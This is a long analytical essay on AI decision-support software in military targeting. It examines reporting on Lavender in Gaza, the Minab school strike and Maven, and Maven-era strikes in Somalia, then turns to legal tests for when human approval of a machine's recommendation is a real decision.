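Lavender identified people rather than buildings as targets. The Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham described it in *‘Lavender’* (2024), an investigation for +972 Magazine and the Hebrew site Local Call based on interviews with six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. By their account, Lavender learned the characteristics of known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, then scored almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to belong to an armed wing. Changing phones often or sharing a messaging group with a known fighter could raise the score. Another program, called Where's Daddy?, alerted officers when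 a listed man had gone home, and aircraft often bombed the house with his family inside.

### Twenty seconds for each name

The officers said the list held 37,000 names at its largest. About two weeks into the war, staff checked a random sample of several hundred names by hand and found that Lavender was right about 90 per cent of the time. The army then approved Lavender for general use. According to Abraham's sources, the army essentially asked officers from then on to treat Lavender's classification of a man as an order, and did not require them to look at the intelligence behind it.

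One source said he usually spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a strike. That was long enough to confirm that the target was a man, which mattered because the armed groups have no women fighters. An officer whose testimony Abraham shared with the Guardian said he had "zero added-value as a human".

If this account is right, these approvals fit the definition of a rubber stamp almost exactly. The check could catch a mistake only when Lavender had listed a woman. Abraham's sources said the people it listed by mistake included police officers, civil-defence workers and fighters' relatives, as well as people who shared a fighter's name and nickname or used a phone that had once belonged to a fighter. Any man among them would have passed the check. Lavender would in effect have decided whether a particular man was a fighter. Hobbes's exception for counsel that people have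 promised to follow also applies, though here the army made the promise for its officers.

The sample is the best argument for the army's conduct on this account, because someone tested the software on cases of the right kind before relying on it, as justified deference requires. But an error rate of 10 per cent in a list of 37,000 would mean 3,700 people listed by mistake. If the sample contained 300 names, ordinary sampling error would put the true figure between about 2,400 and 5,000.

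The test also applied only to the threshold in use when staff drew the sample. One of Abraham's sources said the numbers changed all the time, depending on how broadly the army defined a Hamas operative. When the army used a broader definition, Lavender began to list police and civil-defence workers. If that happened after the test, officers were relying on an accuracy figure for a different list.

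Even on Abraham's account, then, commanders made some decisions themselves. They accepted that about one name in ten would be wrong. His sources also said that in the first weeks commanders allowed up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior fighter. The people who wrote the officer's instructions decided far more than he did in his 20 seconds.

### The military's denial

In a reply the Guardian printed in April 2024, the Israeli military said it does not use an AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or tries to predict whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of operatives whom the military could attack, and said analysts had to examine each target independently.

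In this account, Lavender gathers and organizes information, and a person identifies the targets. That would make it a limited form of decision support, and "adviser" might overstate its role.

Part of the denial is hard to reconcile with the military's earlier statements. In a 2023 talk at Tel Aviv University, the head of the AI centre in Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence agency, described machine learning that starts from known members of a group and finds others who resemble them. That sounds much more like the Lavender that Abraham described than a database.

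The rest of the denial concerns what the rules require. A rule that analysts must examine every target does not prevent officers from spending only 20 seconds on one, just as American states' requirement that a doctor review a claim did not prevent Cigna's doctors from spending 1.2 seconds. However, six officers' accounts cannot show how the whole army worked, and they may describe only particular units in the war's most frantic weeks. Kahn and colleagues think the 20-second figure was probably wrong. The military could settle the point by publishing how long its officers kept each file open, but it has not done so.

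### Who set the limits

Later reporting gives commanders a larger role. *Israel Loosened Its Rules to Bomb Hamas Fighters, Killing Many More Civilians* (Kingsley, Odenheimer and colleagues, 2024), a New York Times investigation, draws on dozens of military records and interviews with more than 100 soldiers and officials, more than 25 of whom had helped to vet, approve or strike targets.

They found that on 7 October 2023, within hours of Hamas's attack on Israel, the military's leaders authorized mid-ranking officers to risk up to 20 civilians in each strike. In earlier wars, officers could often strike only if they concluded that no civilian would be hurt, and a limit above ten was rare. A further order allowed strikes that together endangered up to 500 civilians a day, and the leadership removed that limit two days later. The military acknowledged that its rules had changed after the attack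 but said its forces had continued to act lawfully.

This version supports a different conclusion from Abraham's, because the decisive choice in it is a rule that people wrote and signed. Suppose officers approve strikes on 100 men at home, and Lavender is wrong about ten of them. If each strike may endanger up to 20 civilians, the rule permits up to 2,000 bystander deaths. A perfect version of Lavender would have spared the ten men but left the limit of 20 per strike unchanged. That limit was a maximum, and the average may have been lower. For the people living around a target, the commanders' limit probably mattered more than the software's accuracy.

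Software may still have made the rule practical. Abraham's sources said that before this war the army marked only senior operatives for assassination in their homes, and each case took a lot of work. According to Kingsley and colleagues, the military used up much of its database of vetted targets within days, then adopted AI on a large scale to find new ones. An order to attack thousands of junior fighters has little effect if nobody can find them. Without a machine that could supply the names, commanders might have given a narrower order or none at all.

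Commanders set the limit at 20, but officers applying it also needed to know how many civilians were in a building. Kingsley and colleagues report that officers often relied on a crude model based on phone use across the wider neighbourhood instead of watching the building. The model's estimates therefore often determined which houses fell under the limit. If it estimated 15 people in a house that held 40, an officer would treat a strike as within the limit when it was not.

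The two accounts are compatible. Commanders could have set the threshold and the limit on civilian deaths, while Lavender determined which individuals fell within them. If both accounts are right, describing Lavender as either the decision-maker or merely an adviser would be misleading.

### The first day in Iran

The United States and Israel began their campaign against Iran on 28 February 2026. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that they struck more than 1,000 targets within 24 hours with the help of Maven, and that one strike killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. O'Connor puts the total at 13,000 targets after one month, while other accounts give the same figure for 38 days. The average was therefore roughly 340 to 430 targets a day, and the first day's total was two to three times that.

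The American military has said publicly that it used "a variety of advanced AI tools" to sift large amounts of data in seconds, according to Common Dreams' *Question for Hegseth* (2026). Former officials told O'Connor that these systems largely worked as their programmers intended and that the people behind them may have been unable to keep up. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told him that the software exists mainly to generate as many targets as possible. In his view, leaders have confused the speed and scale of strikes with military success.

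The pace of the first day cannot by itself explain the mistake in Minab, because staff had had years to check the site.

### How the school stayed on the target list

The Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School stood less than 100 yards from a naval base of the Revolutionary Guard, a branch of Iran's armed forces. The building had once been inside the base. An Amnesty International analysis of satellite images, cited by Air Force Times, found that a wall separating the two appeared between 2013 and 2016. By 2026 the school had its own website and was active on social media. Reuters also found it in Iranian business listings.

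On 28 February, missiles hit the school during an attack on the base. Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 teachers were killed. In a September investigation, Bloomberg counted more than 150 dead, at least 123 of them children.

The physical evidence points to the United States. Just Security reports that a geolocated video shows an American Tomahawk cruise missile striking the neighbouring base that day, and that experts who examined pictures of missile fragments found them consistent with a Tomahawk. No other country in the war is known to have Tomahawks. Israel denied involvement in the strike, and two Israeli officials said the Americans had not discussed the target with them beforehand, according to Washington Post reporting in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Turse (2026) wrote in *Pentagon Report* that by 11 March a preliminary American inquiry had blamed a "targeting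 error".

The explanation for the error comes mostly from anonymous sources, who agree that the military's target database still listed the site as part of the naval base. *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026) likewise describes the basic problem as an intelligence record that nobody had adequately updated after the site changed.

In 2019 an American analyst saw the changes at the site and recorded them in a digital intelligence tool that was not connected to the official target database. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* cites the Los Angeles Times for this, and Bloomberg's September investigation also includes it. The Los Angeles Times and Bloomberg reports may not be independent, because the newspaper's article used a reply that the Defense Intelligence Agency had given to Bloomberg. The agency, which runs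 the database, did not directly address the flaws.

Engineers built the database in the 1980s, and staff still enter much of its data by hand. Its automated replacement is years late. Congress's auditors, the Government Accountability Office, reported long-standing problems with the system in 2020. In Syria in the mid-2010s, some of the target data was 10 or 20 years old. The Decoder reports that at least two other intelligence databases have never been connected to this one, so an analyst could do the right thing in one system without changing the list commanders used.

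The age of the photographs does not fully explain the error. The New York Times reported that the images used for the strike were seven years old, which would date them to about 2019. The wall was up by 2016, so the images should have shown it. Officials reviewed the building several times without correcting the entry. Either nobody compared the images with older ones, or someone did and failed to see what a new wall and a separate entrance meant.

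Staff had later chances to find the mistake. Three sources told CNN that the Pentagon's target-development platform displayed repeated warnings to verify old intelligence again, and that staff ignored them for the sake of "expediency". The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) relays their account and adds that analysts could not update everything before the war began. One source said officials knew within days that old information had caused the strike.

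Target vetting, the intelligence agencies' optional check, might also have found the school. Central Command reviewed its targets before the war, but it is unclear whether anyone asked for vetting. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping it on the first day of a new campaign would be unthinkable. Final reviewers who notice something odd about a site can also ask for a pixel-by-pixel comparison of satellite images by computer-vision software. Experts told Albergotti they did not know whether anyone had requested one in this case.

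The Pentagon had meanwhile cut the staff responsible for preventing civilian deaths by about 90 per cent across the department, according to Kalinin (2026), *Провал разведки и технологий* ("Failure of Intelligence and Technology"), an account of Bloomberg's investigation for the Ukrainian magazine Focus. Central Command's team shrank from ten people to one, and no one on the team had checked the Minab site. Ten people might have missed it too, since each would have had 100 targets to check for the first day alone. But they would have had weeks to look, and a site beside a known base would have been a sensible place to start.

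### Where the target came from

Sources conflict on whether AI put the school on the target list. The Decoder, citing earlier reports, writes that Claude, working inside Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. Klare cites senior American officials who said the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify the most important targets. In March, more than 120 Democrats in the House of Representatives asked the Pentagon whether Maven had identified the school as a target.

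Albergotti's sources thought the site had more likely come from a list that American forces had compiled over decades, which Central Command maintains and military lawyers examine. The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude does not directly create targets but helps identify points of interest for intelligence officers. The officials the newspaper spoke to thought new technology was unlikely to have caused the error and blamed a common human mistake.

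Some of this disagreement may come from loose use of the word "suggest". Maven could take a site from the old list, rank it highly and recommend it to an officer as a target. People would then have listed the site, and the software would also have suggested it. Both groups of sources would be right, but their readers would form opposite ideas of what had happened.

If staff chose the first day's targets by working down Maven's ranking, the software helped determine which old entries they used and when. No public document shows the ranking or how staff used it. But a Revolutionary Guard naval base near the Strait of Hormuz would have interested any American planner, so I think the base would probably have been an early target without Maven.

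### What the staff expected of Maven

Bloomberg's September investigation contains the strongest evidence that AI contributed. According to Kalinin's account of the investigation, people familiar with the internal inquiry said that some Central Command staff had expected Maven to detect outdated or contradictory intelligence by itself. This belief was understandable, since Maven combines data from so many sources, but it is the one Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco warned about.

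Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the original data or for finding flaws in the intelligence, and that there is no evidence its software caused the strike. The first claim may accurately describe the company's job. But it also means that some users expected a check that Palantir did not consider its responsibility, so nobody may have been doing it.

The Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran* argues, by contrast, that such platforms let planners choose which data to use and can flag old records and prompt a further check. If someone fed the system outdated data, the institute says, this was a preventable failure to configure it properly. That puts the fault with whoever set up the software, whether military staff or contractors.

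CNN's sources complicate Bloomberg's story. If the target-development platform did warn staff that records were old, software flagged the general problem and people ignored it. That would be more like the doctors who dismiss drug alerts than like misplaced faith in a machine. The public reports don't establish whether this platform was part of Maven, or whether the staff who ignored the alerts also trusted Maven to catch mistakes. In a large headquarters, one group could have bypassed a warning and passed the target to another group that assumed the software had found nothing wrong.

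### The inquiries

As of late November, the Pentagon had not released its findings on the Minab school strike. It began a formal investigation in March under a general from outside Central Command, whom it has not named. According to a CNN report carried by Egypt Independent, members of Congress say that the general submitted a first version of the report in April and that Central Command has held it since. Stewart and Ali (2026), in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*, reported a public demand for its release on 13 July.

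A separate intelligence review has also run late, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. The Defense Intelligence Agency, which might be expected to lead such work, has reason to be careful because the Pentagon fired its director after an earlier agency review contradicted President Trump's claims about strikes on Iranian nuclear sites.

Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argues that the use of old intelligence already shows that American forces failed to take all feasible precautions. A civil court in Tehran held its first hearing on the strike at the end of November, with testimony from survivors and bereaved families, according to *‘They never came home’* (2026), a report by the Iranian state outlet Press TV. Neither the testimony nor the satellite images can establish what an officer at Central Command saw on the screen. The public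 still depends on leaks for that, and the leakers may want to protect themselves, their agency or their software.

### A machine's decision, an omission or bad intelligence

The claim that a machine decided to bomb the school has the least support. Maven would have been the de facto decision-maker only if commanders followed even its bad recommendations, and nobody has published evidence on whether they did. Experts told Albergotti that the military would have removed the site from the target list if anyone had identified it as a school. If they are right, the outcome depended on the database entry, which people had written and others had failed to correct.

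The entry was rather like the "F-14" label on the Vincennes' large screens. Both showed someone's earlier judgement among current data, and the officers who saw it had no obvious reason to doubt it. The person who last described the site may have done so a decade earlier without intending any attack, but in practice had more say over what happened to the school than the commander who approved the strike.

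Militaries made mistakes of this kind before they had AI. In May 1999, during NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. The intended target was a Yugoslav military supply agency nearby. George Tenet, then CIA director, told Congress that officers had used a flawed method to locate the agency, that none of the databases used to check targets had the embassy's current address, and that no reviewer had caught either mistake. One intelligence officer doubted the location and raised his concerns, but they never reached the right person and the strike went ahead.

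Staff may have missed the school because Maven had not flagged it. This error of omission is more plausible than a decision by the machine, but the evidence for it is incomplete. Bloomberg's sources describe an attitude among some staff that fits this explanation, but the inquiry would still have to show that these people handled the Minab target and would have checked it without Maven. It is doubtful that they would have checked it, since staff had overlooked the change in several earlier reviews, and American forces were using very old target data in Syria before Maven existed.

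On the evidence so far, Minab was mainly an ordinary intelligence failure, though reliance on Maven may have removed one of the last chances to catch it. This criticism is weaker than what many critics said in March, but more serious than Palantir suggested in its reply, because a commander who buys a system to connect scattered data will naturally expect it to detect conflicts in the data.

Speed could have contributed even if Maven made no mistake. Suppose one entry in 500 on an old target list is a school, a clinic or something similar. A force that strikes 100 of these targets has about an 82 per cent chance of hitting none of the wrong entries. If it strikes 1,000 with equally good data and reviewers, it will hit two wrong entries on average, and its chance of hitting none falls to about 14 per cent. A force that uses software to strike ten times as many targets can therefore expect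 to act on ten times as many old mistakes, unless someone uses part of the time saved to correct them.

CNN's report of "expediency" is relevant because the school was a fixed building. Officers could have left any site with an old record off the first day's list until someone had rechecked it. They might reasonably reply that a naval base is most valuable as a target before its boats have dispersed, but they could have reviewed the records in January without losing any surprise.

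Albergotti, unlike the critics, argues that AI was unlikely to have made this error, because a closer look at the satellite images or even an internet search could have prevented it, and software can do both for every site on a list. The Decoder reports that some targeting experts also hope for automatic checks against public sources such as Google Maps. This is a good argument for using AI to look for reasons not to strike, but the Pentagon's platform reportedly already had an alert for old intelligence, and staff bypassed it. A second alert would help only if the site stayed off the list until someone answered it.

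Jack Shanahan, a retired general and the founding director of Project Maven, blames the command. He told the Los Angeles Times that there is no excuse for failing to verify intelligence. He said that targeting had declined as a career over two decades of counterterrorism, and that by 2017 he could barely find people to do it. If so, the profession was already short of people who might have questioned Maven's data when the system was introduced.

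### Early Maven strikes in Somalia

One strike cannot show whether AI makes civilian deaths more or less common. Airwars, which records civilian casualties, has tried to answer that question with figures from Somalia. The Pentagon introduced Maven's image-recognition models there in December 2017, a date taken from Katrina Manson's book on Project Maven. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) presents the Somalia research, which Airwars published with The Intercept in November.

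Airwars has tracked alleged American strikes in Somalia since 2007, so it could compare the two years before Maven arrived with the two years after. The counts come from Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), a summary of the Intercept article, and the deaths per strike below are calculated from them.

| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
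| Alleged American strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilian deaths, minimum count | 25 | 79 |
| Civilian deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with reported civilian casualties | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

Civilian deaths more than tripled, mostly because there were more strikes. At the earlier average of deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. The increase in strikes therefore accounts for 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and the rise in deaths per strike accounts for the other 19.

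The increase in the share of strikes that harmed civilians is less certain. About nine of the earlier strikes (one in seven) and 31 of the later ones (one in five) harmed civilians. With so few cases, a difference of this size could easily arise by chance. The figures also cover only the harm that Airwars could document, so if reporting from Somalia improved in the later years, that would raise the later figures.

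A bigger problem is that other things changed at about the same time. Shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump declared part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". Commanders there had previously needed near certainty that the target was present and that no civilian would be harmed, but the administration loosened that rule. It also let officers lower down the chain of command approve strikes, and the military made more use of private contractors. As The Intercept acknowledges, any of these changes could have increased both the number of strikes and the harm each one did.

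Researchers could learn more if they knew which strikes had used Maven, but the Pentagon keeps that secret. They could also compare the months between the new rules and Maven's arrival with the months that followed, when both were in place. A jump at the second date would be stronger evidence of Maven's effect than a jump at the first. But the first period would contain few strikes, so the comparison would give only a rough answer.

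The study is better evidence against advocates' claim that AI reduces harm and makes targeting more accurate. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) finds no sign that Maven did either. If early Maven had brought a large improvement, we might expect deaths per strike to have fallen, but they did not. Still, the looser rules could have hidden a benefit, just as they could have caused the rise. Palantir told Airwars and The Intercept that Maven's technology is critical to protecting civilians in war, but Bot Mutiny's summary includes no figures from the company to support this.

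The software has also changed a great deal since. According to Manson, the first models were less than 30 per cent accurate at detecting objects in unfamiliar terrain and uncertain conditions, and at times less than 10 per cent. These figures may not apply to Somalia, because engineers had trained the models on thousands of hours of drone video from that country. Colin Carroll, who led Maven's integration, told Manson that Somalia was "more of a free-for-all" than America's better-known wars. An army learns less from its software's mistakes when it tests the software where those mistakes attract little attention.

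Shabibi describes one strike in which the software's role is clearer. In October 2019, American special forces raided the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, near the Syrian village of Barisha. While most of the American surveillance was pointed at the compound, Maven detected a vehicle on a nearby road that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. The survivor, Barakat, said he and two friends were on their way home from work at an olive press. His friends died and he lost an arm. The American military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review.

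Maven did not order that attack, and the commander may have had other reasons to think the vehicle was a threat. But he could not have attacked a vehicle he didn't know about. If Barakat's account is true, the software correctly detected a vehicle on the road, and the fatal mistake was a human judgement about who was inside.

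## When an adviser counts as the decision-maker, and what keeps the decision human

The commander near Barisha decided what to do about a vehicle that Maven had detected, whereas an Israeli officer who spent 20 seconds on each name from Lavender, if that account is right, decided very little. Armies have no agreed test for telling such cases apart, but a European court has had to make a similar distinction for bank loans.

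### A credit score that counted as a decision

A lender in Germany refused a loan to an applicant, identified in court papers as OQ, after the credit agency SCHUFA gave a poor assessment. When OQ asked how it had reached the assessment, SCHUFA outlined its method but withheld the details as a trade secret. It also said that it only informed its clients, who made the actual decisions. Defenders of military AI similarly describe their software as only informing the people who decide.

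European data protection law restricts automated decisions about people. Verfassungsblog (2023) lists three conditions for the restriction to apply: there must be a decision about an individual, it must rest solely on automated processing, and it must affect the person legally or in some other significant way. SCHUFA's computers produced its credit scores automatically, and a refusal of credit clearly matters to the applicant, so the dispute was about whether a score could count as a decision.

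In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the CJEU, the EU's highest court, held that a credit score could itself count as a decision. As Cloisters' *CJEU's first ruling on Article 22 GDPR* explains, the judges noted that a low score led banks to refuse a loan "in almost all cases". They also saw that the law would have a gap if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision. SCHUFA, the company that calculated the score, would owe the applicant no explanation, and the bank could not explain a score it had not produced.

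The court therefore ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* points out that this extends the law to companies that only supply scores. According to the law firm Michalsons, the judges sent the case back to a court in Wiesbaden so that it could decide whether German law allowed an exception.

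They did not examine how carefully a bank clerk might have looked at a file. A Dutch appeal court had considered a similar question eight months earlier, in a case about Uber, which had barred several drivers over suspected fraud. Uber said that its staff had reviewed the software's findings, but the court held that the company had not shown the staff's role to be much more than symbolic.

In February 2025 the EU court ruled on the subject again, in a case involving the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A phone company had refused a customer a contract worth ten euros a month because of an automated credit check. The court held that the customer was entitled to an explanation an ordinary person could understand, and that a formula was not enough. One acceptable explanation was how far different personal data would have changed the result. This is close to the working definition of a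 de facto decision-maker, under which an adviser counts as one if a different recommendation would have led to a different decision.

None of these rulings binds an army at war. EU data protection law does not cover national security or the EU's common defence policy, and it does not govern American or Israeli targeting. A person on a target list also has no way to ask for an explanation.

The SCHUFA test is still useful because it depends on what an output does rather than who signs afterwards. Lavender would easily meet the test on Abraham's account, in which the Israeli army drew strongly on its scores. The court's worry about a gap also applies to Minab. Palantir said that finding flaws in the intelligence was not its job, while some of Maven's users reportedly thought the software was doing it.

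But the test does not reliably show whether anyone was careless. A bank that refuses nearly every applicant with a low score may have excellent evidence that the scores are accurate, and a high rate of agreement could come from careful reviewers or idle ones. The court did not need to tell them apart, because its purpose was to give borrowers someone to question. If an army adopted the test, it would have to accept that well-tested software for spotting tanks in open desert also counts as making decisions, even when officers are right to follow it.

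### The duty to verify and the reasonable commander

The First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty, places its duties on the people "who plan or decide upon an attack", including staff who prepare a strike as well as the commander who approves it. They must do everything feasible to verify that a target is neither a civilian nor a civilian object. The United States never ratified the treaty, but its manual on the law of war also requires feasible precautions.

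"Feasible" means practically possible in the circumstances. A crew with seconds to stop a missile can do less than a planner with a month to study a warehouse, so the law requires less of the crew.

The treaty also prohibits attacks whose expected civilian harm would be "excessive" compared with the direct military advantage (quoted in Dorsey, 2025, *Proportionality under Pressure*). No formula sets how many civilian deaths a destroyed bridge would justify, so somebody has to judge whether the expected harm is excessive.

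Courts assess that judgement by the standard of a reasonable commander. An early version comes from the trial of Lothar Rendulic, a German general who had his troops destroy homes across northern Norway as they retreated in late 1944. He expected a Soviet pursuit that never came. In 1948 an American tribunal at Nuremberg acquitted him of this charge because it judged the danger as it had honestly appeared to him at the time.

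The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia gave a stricter version in 2003, when it convicted Stanislav Galić over the siege of Sarajevo. It asked what a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's position would have expected, "making reasonable use of the information available". Commanders therefore have some protection against being judged in hindsight, but they cannot ignore information they could reasonably obtain.

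### How software can weaken that judgement

Dorsey and Bo (2025), in *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle*, dispute that these systems are harmless because they only assist. Drawing on reports of Israel's use of AI, they argue that software has moved into identifying, selecting and nominating targets. They fear that the software's speed and errors, combined with its users' biases, can leave a human in place but with little role in legally important decisions. Those reports are uncertain, and so is the case study based on them, but the concern does not depend on Israel alone.

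Dorsey is particularly worried about numbers replacing judgement. Armies used numerical limits before they had AI, including a cutoff for expected civilian deaths. Suppose that strikes expected to kill ten or more civilians need a senior officer's approval, and software estimates nine deaths for an attack on a single lorry. The cutoff only determines who may approve the strike, but a hurried officer may assume that an estimate below it means nine deaths are not excessive for one lorry. Dorsey acknowledges that decision-support systems can also help protect civilians.

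Bias can affect a decision before the officer sees anything. In the Lieber Institute's *Deciding with AI Systems* (2025), Anna Rosalie Greipl describes software that tries to identify threats from the way people walk. If its training data included few disabled people, it might flag a civilian with an unusual gait as a threat. An officer who also finds the movement suspicious would probably accept the result, so the human check would fail for the same reason as the software.

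*AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (Woodcock and Dorsey, 2026) adds that the legal standard may shift. If every army approves strikes within minutes, a court may come to think that a reasonable commander needs only minutes. The paper cites reports that American forces attacked about 5,000 targets in Iran within 96 hours, 2,000 of which xAI's language model Grok had generated.

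That tempo alone does not show that the checking was poor, because the American military could have provided enough reviewers. The legal question is whether it did, and whether the reviewers had good evidence to check.

A shifting standard is a real danger, but a court could reasonably guard against it by treating a pace that commanders chose as part of the conduct it is judging. A driver who speeds cannot excuse a crash by saying there was no time to brake. Commanders who set a goal of 1,000 targets for the first day of a planned campaign have chosen their pace, unlike commanders who must respond to an enemy's missile attack.

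Woodcock and Dorsey apply the duty to verify to the Minab strike. They rely partly on a former Defense Intelligence Agency analyst, who said in a Sky documentary that the agency's rules required staff to revalidate developed targets every three to five years, that records went unreviewed for longer, and that leaders accepted this. If he is right, they argue, the continued use of those records was arguably reckless. His account is serious, but it comes from one person. Proof that the agency knew its files were old also would not by itself prove that the commander who approved the strike knew.

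### The case that the commander still decides

Many officers and governments hold that a commander who relies on software still makes the decision. Commanders have always relied on information they haven't checked themselves, such as maps, weather forecasts and computer models of blast damage, and the law requires only that they use their information reasonably. Trusting a system that has passed good tests can meet that standard. If the system performs better than a tired analyst, refusing to use it might even be unreasonable.

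On this view, a commander who relies on the system remains fully responsible. American diplomats take a related position in talks on autonomous weapons. In March 2026 they rejected the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead, according to the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained*. They argue that the right amount of judgement varies with the weapon and the mission, so a fixed rule would restrict lawful uses.

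David Deptula, a retired general who planned the 1991 air campaign against Iraq, told Task & Purpose that he draws the line between AI that supports the kill chain and AI that controls it. The kill chain is the sequence of steps from finding a target to striking it. Few of the critics would disagree with him, but they complain that a system can move from support to control while the procedure stays the same.

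The defenders are right that a commander can make a real decision by choosing to rely on something. Suppose a commander reads the software's test results, learns that in open country it mistakes one lorry in 500 for a launcher, and orders officers to accept its labels there but not in towns. That commander has decided how much risk other people will bear and can fairly answer for it. The argument fails if the commander inherited the system, has never seen its error rate and does not know that last month's update changed it. The commander is still responsible, but has made no informed decision to rely on the software.

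### Responsibility without control

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this problem a **moral crumple zone**. Her paper *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) compares the human in an automated system to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the people inside. The nearest human takes the blame for a failure that they had little power to prevent, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it.

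One of her cases is the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, a nuclear power station in Pennsylvania. A valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. A light in the control room led the operators to think the valve had closed, but it showed only that the system had sent the signal to close it. The operators reduced the emergency cooling, and part of the reactor's core melted. They made mistakes, but other people had designed the control room that misled them.

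A targeting officer with ten minutes to review forty addresses is in a similar position. If a bomb hits the wrong house, investigators will find the officer's signature on the approval. If they punish the officer but leave the software, the length of the list and the time allowed unchanged, the next officer will probably make the same mistake.

Armed forces have a good reason to hold people responsible for things they did not personally control. A ship's captain is responsible for a collision that happens while he is asleep, because he trained the watch, wrote the standing orders and could have told the crew to wake him in fog. The same reasoning supports holding a senior commander responsible for a badly reviewed target list. It is a much weaker reason to blame a junior officer who had no say over the pace, staffing or threshold.

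Responsibility can also disappear. After American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, a committee advising the war crimes prosecutor for the former Yugoslavia considered who might be criminally liable. In 2000 it advised against blaming the aircrew, because others had given them the wrong target, and against blaming senior leaders, because another agency had given them wrong information. Each conclusion is understandable, but together they meant that nobody in the chain faced a criminal case at the tribunal. Software adds more links at which someone can say the information came from elsewhere.

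### What American rules cover

The main American policy on autonomy in weapons, the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), mostly does not cover decision support. Its stated purpose is to set policy for autonomous and semi-autonomous functions "in weapon systems". Rosen and Anderson-Samways conclude in *AI Decision Support Systems* that the directive does not cover software that analyses intelligence, recommends targets or ranks courses of action for a commander.

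The directive can cover one task but not a very similar one. Its definition of a semi-autonomous weapon includes functions that cue and prioritise targets for an operator. It would therefore cover air-defence battery software that points out an aircraft. It would probably not cover software that adds a building to a headquarters' target list, although users of that software must still obey the law of war and the rules of engagement.

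Extending the directive would not be enough, because its central requirement is "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". ARI objects that an officer could meet this requirement by authorising a recommendation after only scanning it. The American reply is that "appropriate" has to vary, which is fair for weapons as different as a ship's defensive gun and a bomber. But someone still has to work out what a flexible standard requires in each case, such as the minimum evidence needed before attacking a building in a city.

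The text may already have changed. According to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered an update within 90 days, by 3 September, and a review every year after that. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met the deadline. CSIS wants the update to revise the definition of an autonomous weapon system, but the new definition could still exclude advisory software. Some Democrats fear that the update will weaken human involvement. In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, Senator Ruben Gallego said he did not want the Pentagon to move so fast that it didn't think about the consequences.

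Rosen and Anderson-Samways want the directive to cover decision support and to require one named person to be accountable for each engagement. Naming someone would make it harder to lose track of who was responsible, as happened after Belgrade. But if the named officer could not slow the queue, they could become a moral crumple zone, blamed for a strike they had little power to prevent. The army would do better to name two people, the one who approved the strike and the one who set the conditions for approving it.

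A directive also has a legal weakness, because the executive branch can reinterpret, waive or quietly revise it without Congress, according to an expert quoted by Small Wars Journal. In July 2026 two Democrats and a Republican in the House introduced the Human Authority over Autonomous Weapons Act. The Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Beyer, Barrett, Jacobs Introduce Bipartisan Legislation Requiring Human Control Over Autonomous Weapons* (2026) describes it as a ban on intentionally lethal strikes without meaningful human oversight or a human decision-maker. Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026) reports that commanders would also have to verify AI-generated targets with a non-AI source, a requirement that would apply directly to decision support.

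A Senate committee has put rules on autonomous weapons and military AI into its draft of the annual defence bill. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, the draft otherwise largely supports wider use of AI, and it is uncertain whether the new rules will pass Congress.

Witnesses told members of Congress on 16 September 2026 that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions, according to *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026). They probably spoke at the hearing described in *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*, from the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a bipartisan House body that holds hearings but does not write laws. The five witnesses at that hearing included Steven Feldstein, now at the Carnegie Endowment, and representatives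 of Amnesty International and Human Rights Watch.

Human Rights Watch had already called in June for an immediate moratorium on basing targeting decisions on any AI system. Nobody on the witness list represented the Pentagon or Palantir, so the hearing is better evidence of the critics' concerns than of how American officers review targets. Lenta.ru, a Russian news site that summarised the coverage, said the growing problem is whether the person deciding has enough time, information and authority to make a meaningful choice.

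### Four questions about an approval

Time, information and authority are worth asking about, but an officer can have all three and still approve everything. To find out whether an approval was a real decision, an inspector would need to ask four questions.

1. Did the approver have time to examine the evidence?
2. Did the approver have information that could have contradicted the software?
3. Could the approver refuse in practice, without penalty?
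4. Has the approver a record of catching unsound recommendations?

**Time** is the easiest to check. The inspector would compare how long each file was open, as recorded by the software, with how long a competent person needs to review a target of that kind.

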